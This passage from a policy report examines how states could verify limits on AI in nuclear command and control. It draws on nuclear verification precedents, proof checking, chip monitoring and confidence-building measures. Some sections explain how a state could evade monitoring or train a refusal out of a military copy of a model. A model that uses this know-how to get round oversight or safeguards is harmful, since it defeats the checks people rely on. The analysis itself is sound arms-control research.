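Each side also had to trust the other's instruments. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment and keep it away from the site if it seemed able to do anything unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors stored it in containers with their own locks and seals. When Sandia later built new neutron detectors for New START, Russia examined them for 30 days before approving them, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed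 at Sandia used for New START inspections*. A hashing device for checking command software would probably face a longer examination because it has to connect to the computer it checks, while a neutron detector only needs to stand beside a missile.

Software also has no equivalent of the neutrons that a warhead inevitably emits, whose meaning physicists on both sides agree on. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that nothing comparable yet exists for AI.

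Checking that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it is harder than counting warheads, because an accurate measurement could reveal the design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says that concern about leaks had kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years. Engineers have tried using a computer that takes the detector's measurements and shows the inspector only "valid" or "invalid", but the owner might tamper with the computer and the inspector might use it to spy.

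*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that avoids electronics. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Here, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and leaves tiny bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. The bubble counts would normally form a picture of the object's interior, so the host hides the picture by loading the detectors with its opposite beforehand. If a genuine warhead would add 700 bubbles to one detector and 400 to another, the host preloads the first with 500 and the second with 800. After the test, every detector holds about 1,200, as if the beam had passed through nothing. Random variation is only about 35 either way, so inspectors could detect a fake that added 850 bubbles to the first detector, bringing its total to 1,350.

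The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match the fakes. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including a reference warhead that she believes to be genuine. Suppose there are ten objects and all except the reference are fake. The host prepares nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the reference, and the chance that the inspector happens to pair the reference with the right set is 1 in 10. If a wrong pairing escapes notice 10 per cent of the time, the host gets away with it with a probability of

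1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 0.19.

A second test with fresh random choices would cut this to below 4 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, not on warheads. They tested one pattern identical to the reference and four altered ones, and found that the method could confirm a match without revealing the pattern and could detect significant differences.

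All such comparisons depend on the reference being authentic, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting inspectors choose a reference warhead from a missile in active service, because a state is unlikely to have put a fake there. Hashes have the same weakness but no remedy as good. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the inspectors saw on their first visit, so if the host showed them a decoy then, it will match on every later visit.

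*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to warhead records. It describes a "Warhead Passport" in which a state issues a sealed entry every time it moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead. Each entry comes with a mathematical proof that the change obeyed the treaty, without revealing what the change was. The other side can later demand that particular entries be opened. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure as long as either one does. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

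The proofs show that the entries follow the rules, but not that they are true. Perry and Zhukov expect the underlying national databases to be accurate because a government that loses track of its own warheads risks theft or unauthorised use, and because foreign intelligence might expose false records. A state could keep a similar sealed list of its command software, but leaving a program off that list would be much less risky for the state because it would still know where its warheads were.

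### Proofs that a computer can check

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a certain property for every input within stated limits. Until recently this took experts years and was impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs concern the compiled code, meaning the instructions the processor carries out, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

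Machine-checked proofs could help arms inspectors because inspectors don't have to trust whoever wrote them. A small program called a proof checker goes through each proof step by step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote them sometimes makes things up. American inspectors could accept a proof written by a Chinese model as long as both countries trusted the checker.

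Anthropic's project proved modest properties. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of one type of processor and operating system. But engineers could state a useful property for a launch checkpoint just as precisely, such as that no message leaves unless both key switches are on, and a checkpoint is the kind of small, conventional program that suits this method. Nobody could write an equally precise statement for a model that assesses warnings, because that would need a mathematical definition of what a real attack looks like.

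Even a perfect proof about a program file doesn't show that the computer is running that file. A state could prove that its checkpoint program is safe, let inspectors record the hash, and then load a different program. It could also leave the proved program in place but add a second transmitter that bypasses it, or alter the processor so that it no longer behaves as the proof assumes.

Some computers can restrict what software they run and report it to inspectors. In secure boot, a chip checks each program before starting it and refuses any that lacks approval. Some chips can also sign a report of what they are running with a secret key stored inside them. But inspectors would have to trust the chip and its key, even though the host owns the building and has had years to experiment with the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking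 whether a finished chip matches its published design among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Watching AI chips and training runs

Most of that paper, by a team led from the research organisation RAND, is about a different target. It asks how states could verify rules on the largest AI systems, whose training takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

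- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

They want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

The technical layers rely partly on accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs in another data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the register is accurate. They then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a banned training run.

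For example, 10,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A high-end AI chip can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so together the chips can do about 10²⁵ operations in the month. If inspectors can account for 7 million of the chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 allow about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3 per cent of the total, so the state can't have hidden a training run of 10²⁵ operations on these chips that month.

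Much of this is not ready to use. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods need years of development and that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, though physical inspections of data centres can often replace missing technology. Companies are building some of the tools for commercial reasons, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would be surprised if those were as secure as states demand for arms control.

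Even if all of it worked, it would miss most of the AI that a warning centre is likely to use. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are small pieces of data, such as parts of words or short stretches of sensor readings. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce an answer and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model that sorts missile tracks from false ones might have 100 million parameters and learn from a billion tokens. Training it would take

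6 × 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The table compares this with thresholds from the European Union's AI Act and a much stricter draft treaty. The Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

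| Training run | Operations | Time on one high-end chip |
|---|---|---|
| Small missile-track model | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes |
| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10²² | 290 days |
| Draft treaty: ban begins | 10²⁴ | 79 years |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 790 years |

The small model's training compute is more than seven orders of magnitude below the EU threshold. The draft treaty's monitoring threshold is lower, but it is still about 17,000 times the small model's training compute. The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites, but 16 such chips could train the small model in under two minutes.

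Lowering the threshold far enough to catch a small warning model would mean monitoring university laboratories and many home computers. The layers that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, would work better, because an engineer who built a banned model would know about it however few chips it needed. Baker and colleagues note that these methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small model would probably need only a small team, which would leave few people who could report it.

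### When a military uses a commercial model

Armed forces can get some of their AI from private companies. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to develop military applications, and they expect large general-purpose models to supplement existing military tools. They also describe how AI could enter nuclear command through the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces. Under this strategy, AI helps to interpret incoming information, and one of the five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

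Monitoring chips would detect the training of a model this large but reveal little about military use. The company could have trained the model lawfully, in a declared data centre, for millions of civilian customers. For nuclear command, the important question is where the copies go afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring every copy of a model in use would be difficult. Their most promising suggestion is to stop the model's parameters from leaving a secure data centre and to watch that centre closely. A military would probably reject this for nuclear work, because it would want a copy on its own closed network that still worked if an attack cut outside links.

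A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so a copy fits on a portable drive and is easy to move. Adapting it to military data takes little computation. By the same rule of thumb, further training on 10 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or three hours on one chip. A system designed to find training runs of 10²⁵ operations would not detect either step.

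With a commercial model that anyone can download, inspectors would have their own copy of the original, so they wouldn't have to trust the host to supply an honest reference. If the file at the warning centre had the same hash as the public one, they would know exactly which model it was. But a rival could use that knowledge to work out how to fool the model, which may be reason enough for the host to refuse the inspection. The hash would also stop matching as soon as the military adapted the model.

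For a modified or secret model, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a protected area of the chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The chip could confirm that the military is using the model that inspectors tested, without showing inspectors its parameters. This again depends on hardware that a determined state can't break. Scher and Thiergart also say the science of testing models is too young to verify many important properties.

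They also suggest training models to refuse to help violate international agreements, and think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. A commercial model trained this way might refuse to act as the only judge of a nuclear warning. But a military could train the refusal out of its own copy, probably with no more computing power than adapting the model to its data would take.

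## Commitments made without verification

No nuclear-armed state has offered to let a rival inspect its command software, so for now nobody can check the pledges on human control. Governments have made unverifiable pledges before, and some of them worked.

A signature alone says little. Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will delegate nuclear functions to a machine. Suppose also that 90 per cent of states that mean to keep a pledge of human control would make one, and so would 80 per cent of those that mean to break it, because it costs them almost nothing. If the rival makes the pledge, the probability that it will delegate falls only to

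(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09.

If a state refuses to sign, the probability rises to 18 per cent. A refusal is therefore more informative than a signature, though states also refuse for other reasons. France and Britain, for example, voted against a UN resolution that matched their own policy.

### How a pledge can still work

Pledges are safest when governments promise what they want to do anyway. The superpowers sometimes showed restraint without any written promise. In 2021, CNAS, a Washington research institute, listed neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons as apparent cases of this tacit restraint.

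Leaders have a similar interest in keeping the launch decision for themselves. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to give it up, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, says that reaffirming human control would stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions. But this interest covers only the launch order. A leader who fears a surprise attack may want faster warning, and can automate the assessment of warnings without giving up formal authority.

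A pledge can also influence officials at home. An officer writing the requirements for new warning software has to take written policy into account, and a lawyer or budget committee can cite the policy to block a contract. This works best in countries where officials can safely object.

A pledge gives outsiders a standard for judging a state's conduct if secrets leak. If a leak revealed an automated warning system, a state that had promised human control would have to explain itself, while one that had promised nothing could describe the system as modernisation. The US State Department already publishes such judgments. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reviews the department's reports from 1984 to 2020, which cover political commitments as well as treaties.

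In the earlier illustration of inspections, a cheat gained 4 if undetected and lost 6 if caught. With the same gain but no inspectors, a 30 per cent chance of a leak would deter cheating only if the loss from exposure were at least 9.3, and a 10 per cent chance only if it were at least 36. A public promise makes exposure more embarrassing, but it probably does not make the loss six times as large. Such a promise is more likely to restrain a state that has little to gain from cheating.

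Finally, a pledge can start talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests that Washington could build on the 2024 Biden–Xi statement to open an official dialogue on military AI. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly argues that unilateral steps can revive stalled negotiations and are faster and more flexible than treaties, though they usually lack cooperative monitoring.

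### How a pledge can do harm

People may think a pledge covers more than it does. The Biden–Xi statement does not cover warning systems, and a government reassured by it may put off the harder talks about them. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, wrote that Washington and Beijing had found important common ground but that both seemed to be bringing AI further into their nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Three weeks after the two leaders met, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, were already looking beyond keeping a human in the loop for ways to manage the risks.

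A pledge can also give an advantage to the side that cheats. The worst precedent is the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union joined and then secretly violated on a huge scale. How much an honest state loses depends on what it gives up. It loses almost nothing it wants by forgoing automatic launch, but if it keeps machine learning out of its warning system, its warnings may be slower or less accurate than those of a rival that cheats.

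### The withdrawals of 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the largest arms cuts ever made without verification. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He didn't wait for a treaty, but challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin responded for Russia the next day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* reports that Yeltsin pledged to keep Gorbachev's promises and added new ones, including the destruction of Russia's nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles.

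Some results were immediate. Koch (2012), in a case study of the initiatives, describes bomber crews taxiing their aircraft away from the alert area at all 11 bases of the US Strategic Air Command. By the end of the day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. Soviet satellites could presumably see the change. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, a shorter paper by Koch, reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons.

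Both governments made these commitments largely out of self-interest. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and neither government wanted warheads scattered across new countries. Weapons built for a war in Germany had also lost most of their purpose. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for responding so positively closely matched Washington's.

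NTI's estimate is uncertain, though, because nobody could check the Russian part. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises. Russia replied that it had nearly finished and that the promises were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Without declarations or inspections, neither government could prove its case.

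The United States could also have reversed part of its withdrawal. Sokov and Potter report that civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and that the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. Storing them broke no promise, because Bush had said that some weapons would go into storage.

A state that removed AI from its warning centre could not show a rival anything as visible as departing bombers, and it could reinstall the software much faster than a navy can reload its ships.

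### The Moscow Treaty of 2002

In May 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but had no verification provisions of its own. Drawing partly on interviews with people connected to the talks, Cortino (2025) describes it in *Negotiating Stability* as a "gentleman's agreement" and something of a consolation prize for Russia after the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. Bush had already announced that he would cut warheads anyway.

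The two governments had intended to agree on verification and kept discussing it after they signed, but wanted different things. Cortino says Russia feared inspectors would gather extra intelligence from photographs, spectroscopic readings and environmental sampling. The treaty didn't define a deployed warhead in detail, so each side could count warheads in its own way. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

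Cortino judges that the Moscow Treaty achieved its aim. But the treaty is weak evidence for trusting promises, because each side could still check the other through an older treaty, START I, whose inspections and data exchanges continued until December 2009. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, so the two countries went without inspections for only about 14 months.

New START's last years are a better test. After suspending its participation in 2023, Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits but stopped supplying data. According to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2025), the State Department's report on 2024 found "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the warhead limit, but said Russia "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* quotes the report as saying that Russia was depriving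 the United States of "critical tools" for judging compliance.

Even without inspectors, the American government could therefore rule out a large violation, which is most of what Nitze's test of effective verification requires. Satellites and other intelligence can't rule out serious software violations in the same way, because a single program in one warning centre could be a serious breach. New START expired in February 2026, and RFE/RL quotes the State Department official Christopher Yeaw as saying he knew of no agreement between the two countries, even an informal one, to replace it.

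### Hotlines and notifications

After the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the superpowers also agreed to tell each other more. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles, not security spirals*, notes that confidence-building measures started small, with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline carried typed messages, not speech. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the White House used it to tell Moscow that American warplanes in the Mediterranean were going to investigate an attack on a US ship. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow could check the message against what the planes did.

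Notifications of missile tests work the same way. Since 1988 each country has promised the other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. Each side's satellites would detect an unannounced launch by the other, so each can judge whether its rival is keeping the promise. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue these notifications.

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement is a closer precedent for AI because it deals with nuclear command. Each country promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". That wording left the Soviet Union free to build Perimeter a few years later. Each also promised to notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. There is no public record that Moscow told Washington about the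 false alarm Petrov faced in 1983, and outsiders learned of it only in the 1990s. Promises about visible events have therefore held up better than promises about what happens inside command systems.

An article in Lawfare proposes the 1963 and 1971 agreements as models for an American–Chinese "AI hotline" that would cover civilian as well as military systems. But a hotline would help only if Chinese officials answered it, and in February 2023 they refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". That could be too slow, because a government might have only minutes to decide whether a malfunctioning program is an attack.

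### What the new proposals would reveal

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, produced the most detailed list of confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, in a project for the State Department's arms control bureau. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) sort the measures into four groups: limits on military uses of AI, shared safety standards, better crisis communication, and education and knowledge exchange. They place examples on 12 sliding scales, from steps that need little effort or international cooperation to those that need a lot.

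The easiest step on the scale for AI in nuclear command is a public statement, such as Shanahan's remark that the United States would not have an AI version of "Dead Hand", the nickname for Perimeter. National declarations and bilateral agreements come in the middle, and a multilateral agreement among nuclear-armed countries is at the far end. The scales rank steps by the effort and cooperation they require, not by how much a rival learns from them. A signed agreement on human involvement could take years to negotiate and reveal no more about a country's software than Shanahan's remark did. Only the scale for testing standards ends in inspections.

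In the project's own exercise, players trusted human advisers more than machine ones. Wehsener and colleagues expect that greater familiarity may overcome this distrust. Education might help officials notice an AI system's mistakes, but it might also lead them to rely on the system more.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University took part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. In September 2026 they published joint proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful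 human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang's paper of May 2026 goes further, proposing that neither country should poison the data of AI systems in the other's nuclear command, and that both should keep uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles out of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea as a first step towards a global ban. Jiang notes that command networks may include civilian and dual-use systems, which the two sides would have to distinguish to carry out the promise not to attack. To protect the systems covered by the promise, a state might have to identify them to its rival, giving it a list of targets.

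In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and an AI dialogue. Lonergan expects such measures to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, but not to restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", meaning incidents involving superintelligence, so it may not cover an ordinary fault in a warning program. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

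Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept without a traditional treaty. It sees AI's commercial origins as an advantage because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
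| Declared limits on AI in nuclear command | Which functions a state says it keeps for people | Whether its software matches the declaration |
| Shared definition of human control | What a state means by its pledge | What its officers do in practice |
| Common testing standards | Which tests a military says it uses | The results, and whether the tested version is in service |
| Ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command | Which systems a state considers off limits | Whether a person approved a particular intrusion |
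| Ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles in disputed areas | Where a state says it won't send them | Whether a particular vehicle carries a warhead |
| Incident channel | A state's explanation of an event | Whether the explanation is true, and any faults it doesn't report |

The incident channel would probably help most in a crisis, even though it would reveal almost nothing about how either country runs its nuclear forces. The shared definition would do more for verification, because inspectors can't check a rule that the parties understand differently. Jiang concedes that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances". None of them directly addresses AI that interprets warnings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* comes closer by raising the possibility of agreements on human involvement with early-warning systems.

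### Limits a state sets for itself

Lin would prefer that states not depend on their rivals at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* distinguishes the danger that a rival's AI could help destroy a country's forces from the danger that the country's own AI could fail. Lin considers agreements an unreliable answer to the first, but a state can reduce the second by itself.

The six conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, listed earlier in the discussion of war planning, can guide a military in choosing lower-risk uses of AI. Low-stakes uses let it learn from mistakes that cause only minor inconvenience. Where similar commercial products exist, it can build on the experience and measures of success they provide. The condition that a task have a clear right answer counts against using AI to judge an enemy's intentions.

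Lin doesn't weight the conditions, because they measure different things, and suggests only that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. But counting them could mislead, since a program that meets five could still be unacceptable if the one it fails is the condition that the stakes be low. The list is more useful for finding reasons to refuse a use than for approving one.

Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The United States continuously checks the people who work with its nuclear weapons for problems such as drug misuse or criminal conduct. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying information for a human to review, and that it could recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

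States can also reduce the pressure to automate. According to Jiang, some Chinese experts think a policy of never using nuclear weapons first would simplify command systems and ease time pressure. China has had such a declared policy since 1964, but other states cannot verify it either.

Self-imposed limits make a state safer even if no one else believes it has adopted them. They don't restrict a rival's AI, and they don't reassure the rival unless the state publishes them.

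### National reviews as evidence

A fail-safe review could make such limits more visible. In these reviews, a country examines its own nuclear weapons and command systems for weaknesses that could lead to mistaken or unauthorised use. An American committee reported on one in 1992. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, former senator Sam Nunn, who initiated that review, proposed in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct its own. Congress ordered a new American review in December 2021, and NTI says the United States completed it in 2024.

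Each country reviews itself, so it doesn't need to negotiate with anyone, as NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* points out. Unilateral reviews are among the easiest risk-reduction measures to start, and the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* calls them "the single best prospect for nuclear risk reduction today".

Rivals may also learn more from independent reviews than from a pledge. A state that planned to delegate would have a reason to avoid such a review, because more people would learn of the plan and could leak it. Suppose 60 per cent of states that keep people in control would hold a review, compared with 30 per cent of those that delegate. News of a review would then lower rivals' estimate of the chance of delegation from 10 per cent to about 5, whereas a signature lowered it only to 9. But if a government picks loyal reviewers and publishes nothing,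 a state that delegates could hold a review almost as safely as an honest one, and rivals would learn little from the news.

Reviewers also look for accidents rather than broken promises. They might conclude in good faith that AI makes false alarms less likely and recommend using more of it, while a rival took the review as a sign of restraint.

On 9 and 10 November 2026, former American officials and NTI staff met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing to work on principles for these reviews and discuss how the reviews should deal with AI. The most useful principle for outsiders would be for each government to publish which command functions its reviewers examined and whether AI performs any of them. A government could lie about this, but a later leak or inspection could disprove such a specific claim.

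## Who funds research on AI for verification

Checking more than a pledge or a self-review would require new tools. AI could provide some of them, for example by searching satellite images or comparing a country's declarations with its trade records. Few companies will develop such tools on their own, because the customers for treaty verification are almost all governments and international agencies. The work therefore depends on grants. American agencies fund plenty of research described with the words "AI" and "verification", but little of it is about using AI to help verify treaties.

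### The V Fund

The most direct source of money has been the US State Department's Key Verification Assets Fund, or V Fund, which is authorized by a 1999 law. A small planning office in the department's arms control bureau ran the fund in 2020, according to the department's *Office of Verification, Planning, and Outreach*. Under the department's *BAA-2022-DOS-AVC-001* (2022), the fund can pay for new technology and for maintaining existing monitoring equipment. Companies, universities, national laboratories and non-governmental groups can apply.

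In an undated call from before 2024, the US Department of State's topics for the fund included whether AI could help verify arms control and, separately, whether technical methods could verify AI and autonomous systems. The list also included quantum technology, automatic processing of satellite radar data, and a study of volcanoes in north-east Asia, presumably because seismologists watch that region for North Korean nuclear tests.

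Neither AI question appears in the US Department of State's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for the Key Verification Assets Fund* (2024). One of its two AI topics was how to implement the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the United States launched in 2023. The other was how to reduce the risk of escalation when governments use AI in strategic decisions. Both topics are about managing governments' use of AI. Researchers could still have proposed an AI tool under the nuclear heading, which included stronger monitoring and verification, but the department no longer asked for one. It probably wanted practical results to show the states that had endorsed its new declaration.

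V Fund projects from 2021 to 2023 were small, costing $213,000 on average. The first year usually cost between $50,000 and $150,000, and the department warned applicants that money for later years might lapse. That is enough to pay for a researcher or two and some workshops, but not to build a system and test it in the field. Around 1960, an American panel recommended spending $18 million a year on test-ban seismology, which would be roughly $200 million today, or more than 900 average V Fund projects a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because seismologists had to install stations around the world, while AI researchers can adapt commercial models and buy satellite images. But AI projects would still need realistic data and trials at real sites, which are expensive.

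Applicants for the 2024 funding first sent a paper of up to four pages. Those whose papers the department liked then had two weeks to write a full proposal. Officials weighed relevance to the bureau's mission more heavily than scientific merit, though the mission covered future agreements as well as existing ones.

It is hard to tell what the fund's AI money produced. The department agreed to post final reports only "as appropriate", and it accepted proposals classified up to Secret, so some work may never become public. The clearest public result of the arms control bureau's spending on AI is the 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues, which names the bureau, but not the V Fund, as its sponsor. Sandia National Laboratories helped with the research. The study is about AI in nuclear command, so it contains little about AI as an inspector's tool.

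In the study, Wehsener and colleagues found that officials knew too little about AI to work out how to evaluate AI systems, but couldn't tell whether training the officials or giving them expert advisers would help more. A government that can't evaluate a warning program will also struggle to evaluate a program meant to find hidden missiles. There seems to be no comparable public study from the fund on whether AI can verify arms control.

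The fund issued calls in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The second, the US Department of State's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) Selected Topics* (2023), gave applicants four weeks to respond. No public call appears to have followed the 2024 one, and the bureau that issued that call no longer exists.

### The merged bureau and its calls

In July 2025 the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the old bureaus "were often at odds with each other". As under secretary, DiNanno oversees the merged bureau and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. Research on limiting AI in nuclear command could now belong to either bureau,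 which makes it easier for both to neglect it.

The merged bureau does fund work on AI. Its largest known funding call is the US Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, which offered $4 million in 2026 for two to five projects of up to two years. That sum would pay for about 19 average V Fund projects. The department worries that a model designed to find new medicines can also find new poisons, some as potent as nerve agents. It wants researchers to test such models for dangerous abilities and to develop safeguards that still work when anyone can download the model. It also invites proposals for tools that use AI to detect people illicitly acquiring or making chemical and biological weapons.

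This call concerns proliferation, the spread of weapons to states or groups that lack them, rather than treaty verification. A customs service can act on a program's alert without persuading anyone abroad that it is correct, whereas a government that accuses a treaty partner of cheating has to convince other governments, ideally with a method the accused state accepted beforehand. The department said it would look favourably on proposals that use AI to benefit "relevant WMD arms control and nonproliferation regimes", meaning those for weapons of mass destruction. A winning project could therefore contribute to treaty verification, but none of the call's listed objectives requires it.

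Another 2026 funding call, the US Department of State's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion*, is part of the export control and border security programme. It too aims to stop goods from reaching the wrong buyers.

This preference predates the merger. In 2024, when the V Fund was paying about $213,000 a project, the US Department of State's old nonproliferation bureau offered $2 million through *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* to protect AI laboratories. The same bureau also ran an earlier call on AI models for chemical design, with almost the same wording as the department used in 2026.

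One call, *Activities in support of the Biological Weapons Convention*, did support an arms control treaty. It offered a single award of $2 million over two years. Applications closed on 11 August 2025, the month before President Trump called for an AI verification system for that treaty, so the department can't have designed the call in response to his speech. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that the bureau was trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term".

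### What Congress wants to pay for

Members of Congress have taken more interest in verifying limits on AI itself. The US House of Representatives' *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (2025) lists a study of "geopolitical strategies and verification frameworks for advanced artificial intelligence" twice in its table of contents, once under international security and once under economic affairs. The drafters may not have settled which part of the department should do it, or they may have made a mistake. A House committee approved the bill 27 to 24, according to PolicySoup's *Department of State Policy Provisions Act*.

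A similar idea reappeared in a draft spending bill for 2027. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee planned to fund an initiative on advanced AI development by "foreign adversaries", and that the initiative would produce "verification approaches for potential international agreements". The report mentions no sum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*, the administration had proposed a 29.1 per cent cut to the budget the bill covers before the House passed a version of the bill on 15 July 2026.

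For 2026, the same committee had already directed $10 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to evaluate China's leading AI models and estimate how far they trail American ones. This monitoring takes place without an agreement, and its results could help a government decide whether it wants one.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority. It said this could change as the risks became more pressing. The House provisions suggest that this change has begun, at least for AI built by rivals. They don't show that Congress would accept the same checks on American AI.

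### The nuclear weapons laboratories

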